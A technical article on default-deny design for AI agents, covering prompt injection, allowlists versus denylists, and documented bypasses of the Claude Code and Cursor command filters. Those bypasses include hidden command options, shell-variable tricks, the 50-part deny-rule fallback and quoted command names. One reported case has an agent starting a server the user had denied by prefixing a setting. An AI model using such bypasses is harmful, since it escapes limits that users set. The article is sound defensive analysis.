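# Default-deny design at trust boundaries in AI agent systems

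## What default deny means in an AI agent system

Default deny is an access control rule under which a computer system refuses every request except those explicitly permitted on an allowlist. Under the opposite rule, default allow, the system accepts every request except those explicitly forbidden on a denylist. The two rules can give the same result for requests that someone foresaw and listed, but they differ on requests that nobody foresaw. An AI agent makes many unforeseen requests because nobody writes out its steps in advance.

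### An agent and the boundaries it crosses

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using software tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes models that act for a user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model can request hundreds of tool calls before it returns a final answer.

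The model only produces text, and the harness and tools carry out the actions requested in that text. A designer can therefore put a check between the request and the action. That point is a trust boundary, a place where a request passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise a code repository and email the summary to a colleague. The agent first asks to run a command that lists the files, which crosses the boundary into the shell, the program that executes commands on the machine. It then reads some of those files, crossing the file system boundary. The same disk probably holds the developer's passwords and private documents. To see the repository's open issues, the agent contacts the website that hosts the code, and this request crosses the network boundary to a destination outside the machine. To send the email, it calls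 a mail tool on a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to agents, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling outside tools. The mail tool presents a credential, a token that gives it the developer's authority at the mail service. Every credential has a scope, the extent of access it grants, which here might cover only sending mail or the whole mailbox.

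One check rarely covers all five boundaries. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks a program can reach. But the sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, as Bolin notes, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. If Codex did the developer's task with an MCP mail tool, the sandbox would restrict the file listing but not the email.

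### Prompt injection

The risk in the example comes from what the agent reads, not from the developer, because strangers can write text that ends up in a repository or its issues. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes prompt injection to the way language models work. A model receives one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, without separating instructions from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field. Developers can prevent that completely with parameterised queries, which stop the database from reading the field as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks they may never get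 one. Filtering out known attack phrases does not solve the problem either, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The post therefore treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks. An agent that has read untrusted text may issue any request its permissions allow, so if a model's output can trigger a tool, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to that tool. The developer has to ask what a stranger could do with the agent's shell, disk and mail token.

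Both halves of the example have real counterparts. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026), which summarises a Cisco report, describes a malicious issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issue reached an agent through an MCP server and led to the exfiltration (unauthorised transfer out of a system) of data from private repositories. In another case, the attacker did not need to fool a model because the tool itself was hostile. A fake software package imitated an email integration and silently copied outgoing messages to the attacker.

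Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions. In a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 attempts worked. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives newer figures from a Gray Swan test, in which attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In browser tests, the rate was 3.7% for the model alone and zero across 129 scenarios with two added safeguards, one of which blocks dangerous actions before they run. The zero rate is therefore partly due to a check outside the model, and it applies to only one set of attacks. *FrontierBreach*,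 from the security company PromptArmor, reports that the company's own attacks still succeed against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Training a model on more attacks does not reliably make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on the output of two automated attack tools. Up to 47.5% of new attacks succeeded against the version trained on 7,132 successful attacks, compared with up to 27.5% against the version trained on 4,282. The test had only 40 tasks, all known weak spots. The researchers' explanation, that the larger collection consisted largely of the same few tricks in new words, is still plausible.

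### Allow, deny and ask

A check at a trust boundary can allow a request, deny it, or ask a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a type of rule for each. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A deny rule for all commands of the AWS command-line tool therefore blocks even a harmless listing command that a narrower rule allows. The program, not the model, enforces these rules. Anthropic explains that instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts but not what Claude Code allows. An injected instruction can't change what Claude Code allows either, at least while the agent cannot edit the file that holds the rules.

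The order of the rules resolves conflicts between them, and the default applies when no rule matches. Under default deny, the system either refuses an unmatched request or shows an approval prompt, which asks the user before the agent acts. Approval prompts are compatible with default deny because the action stays blocked until the user approves it, but the protection they provide depends on how carefully the user reviews each request.

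Sometimes a check fails to produce a decision, for example because it times out or cannot parse a command. It fails closed if the request is then refused, and fails open if the request is allowed. A system with a careful allowlist can still fail open, which makes it default allow for requests that its check cannot parse.

For the repository task, a reasonable allowlist would let the agent read files in one folder, fetch pages from the code host, and send one message to one colleague using a token that can only send messages.

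Default deny prevents an agent from using an unrecognised capability, such as a new tool, until someone has reviewed it. This matters because MCP servers can change the tools they offer in the middle of a conversation, as Bolin mentions. Suppose a server adds a tool that deletes branches of the repository. Under default allow, the agent can use it at once, possibly just after reading a hostile issue, so a stranger's text could destroy work.

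A comment in the code points to a web address that nobody has listed as allowed. Letting the request through could send out anything the agent has read so far, even when the agent is only fetching a page, because the address itself can carry data. A second recipient on the email creates the same risk.

Suppose a mail service introduces a broader token scope that the agent system doesn't recognise, and a tool requests it. The task only requires sending one message, but with the broader token, an agent under an attacker's influence could read years of email, including password resets for other accounts. The damage may also continue after the task ends, since a token can remain valid after the agent has stopped.

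Any of these refusals could be a mistake. If the unlisted address holds documentation needed for the summary, default deny either interrupts the developer or makes the summary worse.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule is about as old as shared computers. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) credits it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. The credit is a little uncertain because many early ideas spread by word of mouth or internal memo, according to a footnote on the original journal page, reproduced in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) for a computer security course. Glaser worked on Multics, a time-sharing operating system at MIT. Glaser's *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967) describes lists that define each authorised user of a file, but does not state the general rule.

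*Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) states default deny in full as the first of five design principles: "Base the protection mechanisms on permission rather than exclusion." In Multics, every stored object had a list of the users who could access it. When a program requested an object, the system compared the program's identifier with the list and denied access if it found no match.

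Even Multics allowed an exception to default deny. An owner could open a file to a whole project and add an entry that shut out one member. Saltzer concedes in a footnote that this breaks the principle, but defends it because the alternative was to list every other member by name. To make such exceptions work, Multics sorted each access list so that the most specific entry applied first. In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides an allow rule even when the allow rule is more specific. This makes prohibitions easier to rely on but somewhat less convenient, because a user cannot forbid a family of commands and then permit one of them.

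Saltzer and Schroeder called this rule "fail-safe defaults" and made it the second of their eight principles. They argue that in a large system "some objects will be inadequately considered", so it is safer to deny access to those objects by default. The new branch-deleting tool in the example is one such object.

They also argue that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which is safe and soon noticed. An error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* note that people whom the system wrongly refuses report it quickly, while attackers whom it wrongly admits do not. The slides also note that most systems offer many ways to write the name of one file, and that web servers have leaked files because their denylists missed a variant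 spelling. An allowlist would refuse that spelling because it refuses anything not on the list.

The argument from mistakes applies only partly to agents. A refusal is still safe, but the agent loop returns it to the model as tool output, and the model may try another way. The developer may then not find out that the allowlist had a gap unless someone checks the log. Failed tool calls may also be the early stages of an attack, which is why David C recommends monitoring them.

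### Least privilege and complete mediation

An allowlist can also contain an entry that permits too much, and this mistake produces no complaints. Default deny doesn't prevent it. A system that refuses everything unlisted but lists "any shell command" is still default-deny, yet it protects very little. The principle of least privilege addresses this problem by limiting every program and user to the smallest set of privileges the job requires.

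The smallest set of permissions an agent needs is hard to determine. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting site. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and untrusted text from the page is already in its prompt. A phone app's developer can set its permissions once because the app does a fixed set of things, but the permissions an agent needs depend on a task that isn't known until the user types it.

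Default deny also depends on complete mediation, the principle that the system must check every access to every object. A default has no effect on a request that the system never checks. The slides give an example from an early version of Java, whose libraries relied on about 70 separate calls to a security check. If the programmers forgot one, that path was unprotected regardless of the policy. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to agents in a design called AgentSandbox. A short-lived agent handles each task, and a firewall inspects every message between it and outside services, not just the first.

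It is not obvious where to put this check. An agent that works through a browser sends clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks would treat posting a comment the same as making a purchase. A second model could be used to classify actions by their meaning, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an attacker can search for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate checker gets wrong. This is a reason to put the final check in ordinary software, such as the operating system features that enforce a sandbox.

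Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings, not absolute rules, and took a violation as a reason to review that part of the design. Their list also includes ease of use, which Saltzer had seen the need for in Multics. He wrote that if one administrator has to set every permission, the administrator becomes a bottleneck and users pick up habits that bypass the controls.

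## Why refusing the unknown closes rare attack paths

Saltzer and Schroeder defended default deny by arguing that designers of a large system will overlook things. A small model shows how much an oversight can matter at a trust boundary, and what a system loses by refusing everything that nobody has reviewed. The model's numbers are all invented for illustration.

### A denylist built from past attacks

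Suppose an attacker has taken control of an agent through prompt injection and wants to send stolen data to a destination on the internet. A million destinations would serve. Past attacks are spread over them by Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts: the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third appears a third as often, and so on. The item at rank n has a weight of 1/n, so the n most common items together have a weight of

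H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58.

A security team studies the record and puts the 1,000 most common destinations on a denylist. The list covers H(1,000)/H(1,000,000) = 7.49/14.39, or about 52% of past attacks. The other 48% went to 999,000 destinations that each appear very rarely. Each tenfold increase in the list's length adds only 16 percentage points, so a list of 10,000 covers 68% and a list of 100,000 covers 84%.

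An attacker who can choose a destination will pick one of the 999,000 that the blocklist leaves out, and will get through every time. A blocklist with 84% coverage still leaves out 900,000. The 52% and 84% describe what attackers did before the blocklist existed, so they would be fair estimates of protection only if future attackers picked destinations at random from the same record. Under default deny, the system refuses any destination that isn't on its allowlist, even one that never appeared in the record.

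Not every attacker adapts, though. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018), which reviews data on attacks against ordinary software, reports that attackers exploit only a fraction of tens of thousands of possible vulnerabilities, and that a handful account for the vast majority of attacks. In one historical record, two previously unknown flaws accounted for two million attacks. A short denylist helps against such attackers. But because past attacks are so concentrated, the denylist will look more effective on past data than it will be against someone targeting a particular victim.

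In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapted to 12 language model defences beat most of them over 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found near-zero attack success. The designers of these defences had made the same mistake of measuring protection against a fixed set of attacks, even though the defences were not lists of destinations.

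There is more direct evidence about denylists. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 denylists of shell commands from public projects that use coding agents and looked for other commands with the same effect as the blocked ones. For each of seven file operations, such as reading or deleting a file, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that tried to block the operation missed at least one way of doing it. Less popular commands were generally more likely to be missed, which fits the model. To block file reading completely, a list would need 217 more entries on average. These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some commands.

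A language model did the searching, and the full evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use. An attacker who needs only one gap in one list can presumably find it for less.

### What an allowlist leaves open

Under an allowlist, the attacker has to work through something the agent is permitted to use. Suppose the list has m entries and each is exploitable with probability q, independently of the others. An entry might be exploitable because the site accepts uploads from strangers, so that an attacker can collect stolen data there. The chance that no entry is exploitable is (1 − q)^m, and the chance of at least one way through is

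1 − (1 − q)^m.

At q = 2%, a fairly careful list has about an 18% chance of containing a way out if it has 10 entries and a 64% chance if it has 50. Researchers have found entries that allow a way out in several commercial agents. A successful attack is less likely than these figures, because somebody still has to find the opening and take control of the agent.

A short list helps the defender because a person can review 50 entries but not 999,000. If a review lowers q to 0.5%, the chance of an opening among 50 entries falls from 64% to 22%. Cutting the list to 10 entries instead, without any review, lowers the chance to 18%.

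The assumption that entries are independent is convenient but probably false, because permitted sites often share a hosting company, a login system or a software library. If all 50 entries were always exploitable at the same time, the chance of an opening would be only 2%, but an attacker who found the flaw could use every entry. If no two entries were ever exploitable at once, the probabilities would add up to 100%, making an opening certain. So if we know only q and m, the chance of an opening could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. The expected number of exploitable entries is one in every case, but a shared cause makes failures rarer and larger, which matters to a company that gives thousands of agents the same list.

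Some entries are also riskier than others. One entry with a 50% chance of being exploitable adds about as much risk as 34 entries at 2%, so removing it may reduce risk more than trimming the rest of the list. But the risky entries are often the useful ones. Chen and Lin found that commands able to perform several file operations got past a median of 664 denylists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. They attribute this to people leaving versatile commands off denylists because they need them for harmless work. Someone writing an allowlist would want to include the same commands for the same reason.

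### What refusals cost

Default-deny also interrupts legitimate tasks, at a rate that follows a similar formula. If a task needs k resources and each is on the allowlist with independent probability c, the task runs without a refusal with probability c^k. At c = 98% and k = 20, that is about 67%, so about one task in three hits a refusal even though the list contains 98% of what tasks need. With 50 resources, only 36% of tasks run without a refusal. For 95% of the 20-resource tasks to do so, the list would have to contain about 99.7% of what they need.

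Missing resources tend to cluster in the same tasks rather than occur independently, and here that probably helps the user. A job in an unfamiliar programming language might need five unlisted sites, while routine jobs need none. With this clustering, more than 67% of tasks would run without a refusal, up to a limit of 98%, and the remaining tasks would each meet several refusals.

The effect of a refusal depends on how people respond to it. Portland State University's course page *Access Control and Authorization* describes a habit among administrators of SELinux, a Linux access control system, of turning off enforcement entirely when it causes a permission error. The page compares this to disabling a smoke detector because it keeps going off. A milder response is to add entries until the complaints stop, but if a team expands a list from 10 entries to 50 this way, the chance of an opening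 rises from 18% to 64% at the same q. Raising c usually means raising m as well, and the model doesn't determine where a team should stop. That depends partly on how often real users are interrupted, which Anthropic has measured for Claude Code's approval prompts.

### Ranum's case against default allow

Marcus Ranum, who wrote a firewall product in 1994, ranks "Default Permit", his name for default allow, first in his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. Early network managers blocked three kinds of incoming internet traffic they knew to be dangerous and let everything else through. Whenever someone found a flaw in a service that was still open, the managers had to decide whether to block it before an attacker used it. Ranum treats this kind of arms race as the symptom of a bad default.

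"Enumerating Badness", or listing everything harmful, is second on the list. Ranum writes that it made sense when there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network. By the time of the essay, a typical antivirus program recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and industry analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate applications installed. Listing those 30 and blocking everything else would be less work.

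The essay also describes a banking website that Ranum consulted on. The client wanted to divert known attacks to a dead end, but Ranum persuaded the client to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses. He reports that the site held up well. This is a single anecdote from the person who designed the defence, and a banking site is close to ideal for an allowlist because its owner decides which addresses exist.

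Ranum expects executives to object that nobody could know all the applications a large company relies on, and replies by asking how anyone can call themselves a chief technology officer without knowing what their technology is doing. This is a good point about management, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Ranum asks the officer only for a vague idea of what is running, which isn't enough to write an allowlist.

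### Legitimate needs also have a long tail

Bruce Schneier took the other side in a published exchange with Ranum, reprinted in 2011 as Schneier on Security's *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting*. He argued that computers are too complicated and applications too varied for a fixed list of allowed applications to make sense, except in constrained environments such as hotel lobby computers. He still expected allowlists to spread, because the iPhone's approved app store had not hurt its sales.

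Kurt Wismer, commenting under the essay, cited data from allowlist vendors showing that legitimate programs outnumber malicious ones by orders of magnitude. Ranum counted more viruses than legitimate programs because he compared all the world's viruses with the programs on one machine. That comparison is reasonable for the owner of a machine that runs the same 30 programs every month, but less reasonable for a general-purpose agent, which may need a documentation page that no task has needed before.

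Human browsing data give an idea of the size of the problem. *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web* (Ruth, Fass and colleagues, 2022) analysed traffic from several hundred million Chrome users. On Windows, the top 100 sites accounted for just under 40% of page loads, the top 10,000 for around 70% and the top million for over 95%. The study found no natural cutoff between the popular sites and the long tail. In the imaginary attack record above, the top 100 account for 36% and the top 10,000 for 68%, so people's ordinary needs are spread over the web in much the same way as the attacks in the model.

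If a list of the top million sites covers 95% of page loads, and each load is treated as independent, only 36% of 20-page tasks would run without a refusal. With a list of the top 10,000 sites, fewer than one in a thousand would. These estimates overstate the problem because people return to the same sites, so page loads aren't independent. The estimates are also based on people's browsing, and an agent doing research might well visit more obscure pages than a person would.

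The tail is easier to manage for tools. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports that four tools made up 92% of the calls in its Claude Code runs, although the program offers dozens. An allowlist of those four would still interrupt most long tasks, but a team can review a few dozen tools and permit nearly all of them. Reviewing every tool stops being practical once an agent can find outside tools for itself. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws on 177,000 tools available through MCP.

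The objection is right that refusing the unfamiliar will block some of the work that people bought a general-purpose agent to do. But rare attacks differ from rare legitimate needs because attackers look for the gaps in a list. An allowlist that omits 2% of what tasks need will refuse about 2% of those needs, whereas an attacker can send every attack through the 2% of attack paths that a denylist omits.

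### How far the argument goes

If an attacker can discover what a denylist blocks, at least one unlisted path works, and switching to it takes little effort, then future attacks can succeed at any rate, no matter what share of past attacks the denylist covers. Default deny relies on complete mediation, which means that everything crossing the boundary is checked against the allowlist. If that holds, any attack across the boundary has to use something on the allowlist.

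Blocking more entries does not necessarily reduce the number of successful attacks. If one permitted entry serves the attacker's purpose, closing 999,000 others makes no difference. The benefit depends on q and the downside depends on c and k. All three must be estimated from evidence about real agents, and some of that evidence is limited. *How are AI agents used?* reports that there is little data even on whether agents mostly work in constrained environments, where a short list would be enough, or in open ones.

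An allowlist of tools stops an attack only if the attacker needs a tool that the user's task does not, so its benefit can vary widely. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents, compares the engine with such allowlists. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in an agent's input, the allowlists blocked between 82.7% and 86.8% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, where the attacks targeted tools the task required, they blocked 32.4% of 212. Sapien's policies can also restrict how a tool is used, for example by letting the agent email only the original sender, and they blocked 64.6% of the same 212 attacks. Real attackers can also target tools the task requires, so the Toolathlon result is probably the safer guide to what an allowlist achieves by itself.

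## Shell commands: Claude Code's filter and its eight bypasses

An allowlist of tools does little against an attack that uses a tool the task requires. For a coding agent, that tool is usually the shell, which the agent needs to run tests and search files but which can also wipe a disk or send a password to a stranger. Permitting or refusing the whole shell is too coarse, so the makers of coding agents write rules about individual commands. In 2025, Claude Code's rules applied default deny to commands and default allow to the details of each command.

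### How Claude Code chose what to run without asking

A shell command is a line of text whose first word normally names a program. The rest are arguments, including options that change what the program does. For example, `sort names.txt` prints the lines of a file in order, but with one extra option, `sort` writes the result to a file, overwriting any existing contents.

RyotaK (2026), a security engineer at GMO Flatt Security, describes the filter in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*. The investigation started after Claude Code ran a command without asking. The filter required approval for any command that was not on the user's own list or Anthropic's default list. The default list contained commands that normally only read and print, including `echo`, `man`, `sed` and `sort`.

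Because some of these commands have options that write files or start other programs, Anthropic checked each command against a regular expression, a pattern that the text had to match. The pattern for `sort` rejected the option that writes to a file, as well as characters such as semicolons, which would let a second command follow the first. It accepted every other option. Claude Code could therefore run a listed command with an option that nobody had considered without asking the user, although it still asked about unlisted commands.

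### The eight bypasses

RyotaK found eight ways to run arbitrary commands without approval. Four used dangerous features missing from the denylist. The manual viewer `man` has an option that sets the program used to display pages, and `sort` has one that sets the program used to compress temporary files. The filter blocked other options of both commands but missed these. The `history` command could write text chosen by an attacker to any file, including one that the shell runs when it starts. The text editor `sed` can run a shell command through an instruction in its scripting language, so even a complete denylist of its options would have missed this.

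In two cases, the filter and the program interpreted the same options differently. Git accepts shortened option names, but the filter checked only for the full name of a dangerous option. The `xargs` command runs another program on a list of inputs, and only some of its options take a value. The filter treated them all as taking one, so after an option that took no value, it skipped the next word and approved the harmless command name that followed, while `xargs` ran the skipped word as the command.

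The remaining two bypasses relied on the shell, which rewrites parts of a line before any program receives it. A shell variable is a name that the shell replaces with stored text. In one bypass, the filter treated a long word in a command for the search tool ripgrep as a single search pattern. The shell then replaced the variables in that word with spaces, so ripgrep received several arguments, one of which told it to run a program. The other bypass didn't depend on a particular program's options. An attacker could chain variables so that the command looked like a harmless `echo` when the filter checked it, and the shell would assemble the blocked syntax afterward.

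More denylist entries would have covered the missing features, but the `xargs` and variable flaws arose because the filter parsed the command line incorrectly. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), the public database entry for these flaws, attributes them to parsing errors and rates their severity 8.8 out of 10. An attacker also needed prompt injection, for instance through a hostile file in a repository, to make the model request the command.

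Anthropic fixed the flaws in version 1.0.93 by replacing the denylist of arguments with an allowlist. According to Anthropic's later release notes, since November 2026 Claude Code has asked before running `which`, a command that locates programs, with any option outside a set meant for lookup and display. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) includes a similar rule for environment variables, which are settings that a user can place in front of a command. Only variables known to be safe, such as those for language and time zone, now pass without a prompt. If Anthropic leaves a harmless option off an allowlist, the user gets an unnecessary prompt.

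An allowlist of options can still fail if the filter parses an option incorrectly. In April 2026, Anthropic fixed a flaw in which an option written with a backslash passed as read-only and could lead to arbitrary code execution. The list of automatically approved commands has also grown, and each addition gives an attacker another command to try. In March 2026, Anthropic added 17 commands in two releases and said some were meant to reduce prompts.

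### An allowlist that permitted too much

An earlier flaw in Claude Code came from an overly broad list of safe commands, not a gap in a denylist, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025). An attacker who influenced the agent could have it read a file and send the contents over the network without the user's confirmation. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4.

This flaw had a severity score of 7.5, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on the integrity of the user's data. The eight bypasses scored high on both because they let an attacker run any command. But attackers often only want to steal a file, and here the filter allowed that while working as designed. Switching to an allowlist would not have helped, because the filter already used one. Someone had to check what each allowed command could do, including whether it could contact another machine.

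### Commands with more than 50 parts

A single line can join many commands. Claude Code splits such a line and checks each part, to catch any forbidden command joined to a permitted one. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026), which draws on leaked source code, reports that Anthropic's engineers capped this analysis at 50 parts because analysing very long lines had frozen the interface. Above the cap, Claude Code showed a general approval prompt and did not apply the user's deny rules. A code comment described asking the user as the "safe default".

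Adversa AI, a security company, wrote a deny rule for `curl`, a program that transfers data over the network. Claude Code refused to run `curl` when it was the only command. When `curl` followed 50 commands that do nothing, Claude Code reported that the line had too many parts to check individually and asked the user whether to proceed. If the user agreed, `curl` ran. Adversa AI says that automated environments may approve such a prompt with nobody watching.

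The flaw Adversa AI reported is real, but its headline makes two doubtful claims: that Claude Code bypassed the deny rules "silently", and that it did so because checks used too many tokens. The prompt included a notice that the check was incomplete, although it didn't mention that a deny rule existed. The engineers' problem was a frozen interface, and Adversa AI's own preferred repair relies on deny rules being text comparisons that take little compute.

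When a check cannot finish, its result should be at least as strict as the strictest result it could have reached. If a deny rule might still have matched, the program should refuse the command rather than ask the user. Asking does stop the command from running without approval, but someone who writes a deny rule has already decided and doesn't expect to be asked again, especially during a long build. Asking becomes a safe fallback once the program has compared every part of the command with the deny rules and found no match, because the check can no longer lead to a refusal.

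Adversa AI's preferred repair is for Claude Code to compare every part with the deny rules first and apply the cap only to the slower analysis. A one-line code change could instead refuse any command with more than 50 parts, which is safe but would block some legitimate builds. Adversa AI also found a newer parser in the same code that already checked deny rules before giving up, but the public version of Claude Code did not use it. All of these approaches require Claude Code to split the command line correctly. If it can't, it has no complete list of parts to compare, and only refusing the command is certain to comply with the deny rules.

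It is unclear which release fixed the problem. In an update dated April 4, Adversa AI wrote that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" it in version 2.1.90, under the name "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation". Anthropic uses that phrase for version 2.1.90, but in an entry about PowerShell, the Windows shell. The reported flaw concerned Bash, the usual shell on Linux. The closest Bash fix came in version 2.1.98 on April 9. It addressed the same kind of failure with a different trigger, in which deny rules turned into prompts when a line combined a change of folder with certain other commands.

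The failure recurred in other forms. Version 2.1.101 fixed a bug that let a hook, a user's script that runs before a tool call, turn a denial into a prompt. The documentation says deny rules come before ask rules, but until November 2026 Claude Code did not refuse a command that matched both an exact ask rule from the current session and a broader deny rule. The release that fixed this also added a setting that denies any call that would otherwise wait for approval. In unattended runs, this removes the danger that a script will approve a prompt automatically.

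### Cursor withdraws its denylist

The code editor Cursor used default allow for whole commands. In its auto-run mode, the agent could run any command that was not on a denylist written by the user. Backslash's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025) describes four ways around the list. An agent could encode a command to hide its name, enclose it in a subshell (a second shell started from the first), or write it to a script file and run the file. It could also add quotation marks inside the command's name, which the shell removes before running it. There is no limit to the number of quotation marks an agent can add, so no list can contain every spelling of a command.

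The denylist also failed when nobody was attacking it. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user had put `npm`, a tool for managing and running JavaScript projects, on the denylist to stop the agent from starting a server. The agent put a setting in front of the command, a common practice, and the server started.

When Backslash, a security company, reported the problem, Cursor first replied that users could have added shells such as `bash` to their denylists. That reply had some logic, because anyone who can start a shell can run everything else, but blocking shells also stops an agent from running many ordinary build scripts. Cursor later told Backslash that it was deprecating the denylist in release 1.3, and Backslash has since reported that Cursor removed the feature completely.

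### Why permitting Python permits nearly everything

A rule that allows any command beginning with `python` is broad, even though it names only one program, because Python is an interpreter, which runs the instructions in a script. Those instructions can read any file the user can read, connect to any server and start other programs, including ones that a deny rule forbids. The filter checks only the word `python` and perhaps a file name, not the script's contents. An agent that can edit files can therefore write a script and then run it, and both steps comply with the rules.

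An allowlist of 30 commands that includes Python therefore gives an agent about as much access as a list that contains only Python.

Shells have the same effect, and so do some programs that do not look like interpreters. `npm run build` runs whatever the project's settings file specifies. The search command `find` can start a program for each file it finds. According to Anthropic, until version 2.1.113, in April 2026, a user's rule allowing `find` also approved its options for running programs and deleting files. The same release extended Bash deny rules to forbidden commands run through a wrapper such as `sudo`, which starts another command with different privileges.

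A user could instead permit a specific script with fixed arguments. This helps as long as the agent cannot change the script or anything it loads. Coding agents seldom meet this condition, because running tests executes code the agent has just written. The operating system can still restrict what that code can access, whatever language it is written in.

### The case against checking text

RyotaK concluded that developers should prefer allowlists to denylists. Niyikiza, a critic of this kind of filter, argues that the mistake was checking text at all, since the shell interprets the same text differently from the filter. A filter can only predict what the shell will do with a line.

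Cursor's record supports this argument. Backslash had advised users to switch to Cursor's allowlist, but attackers could bypass that too. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in versions before 1.3. An attacker could run programs that were not on the list by using command substitution, a shell feature that runs one command inside another. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes a similar flaw in versions from 1.3.4 up to 2.0, involving a different kind of shell expansion, and rates its severity at 9.8. In both cases, Cursor misread the command it was checking against a correct list.

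A filter can also be bypassed with a different file name, without any unusual shell syntax. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) concerns symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files. If a user denied Claude Code access to a file, it could still read the file through a link with a different name. The operating system has to find the real file to open it, so a check there would apply to the file itself.

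Stricter text checks can also block harmless work. In September 2026, version 2.1.259 of Claude Code began applying the rules against reading certain files to file names inside Bash commands. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026) reports that Claude Code then refused `npm run build` for users with a rule protecting folders called "build", presumably because the last word looked like the folder's name. Anthropic reversed the change the next day, which reopened the gaps it had closed, including some ways of naming a protected file in an option.

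Anthropic describes deny rules as "a convenience mechanism to constrain well-intentioned agent actions", not as a barrier against attackers. That description comes from the company's March 2026 reply to a bug report, which spitfirecowboy's *0008 the receipt was lying* reproduces. The reply recommends the operating system or a sandbox for a hard boundary. The blog's author objects that the report was about Claude joining commands together, as it ordinarily does. The objection is fair, because deny rules meant for well-intentioned agents should at least work on them.

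Niyikiza's argument is convincing when the filter is the only protection. It is weaker if there is also an operating-system sandbox, because command rules can make distinctions that the sandbox cannot. Uploading code to a test branch uses the same program and server as uploading it to the main branch, so a sandbox that checks only files and destinations would treat them alike. A command rule can allow one and require the user's approval for the other. If the rule misclassifies a command, the sandbox still limits the damage, provided the command runs inside it.

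### Prefix rules in Codex

Codex combines the two layers. Its sandbox limits what commands can reach, and OpenAI's *Rules* explains how users control which commands may run outside it. A prefix rule pairs the first few words of a command with a decision to allow it, prompt the user or forbid it. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest.

Codex compares the rule with the command's argument list, the separate words that a program receives when it starts. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed change on GitHub, matches any command that begins with those three words, but not one with an option between `pr` and `view`. Claude Code's wildcards are looser. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports that Claude Code now warns users at startup about allow rules with a wildcard before the subcommand, because these also match options inserted there.

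Codex splits a line that joins several commands and checks each part only if the line consists of plain words and simple connectors. If the line contains variables, wildcards, redirection or other advanced syntax, Codex treats the whole line as one call to the shell without interpreting it. A rule that allows `git add` cannot match such a line, because the first word is now `bash`. Both variable tricks that worked on Claude Code used syntax that Codex does not interpret.

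This caution protects allow rules better than forbid rules. By the same logic, a rule that forbids `rm`, the command for deleting files, wouldn't match an unsplit line that contains it. The sandbox and approval settings would then determine how the line is handled, so the system could ask the user to approve a forbidden command, much as Claude Code did when a command exceeded its 50-part limit.

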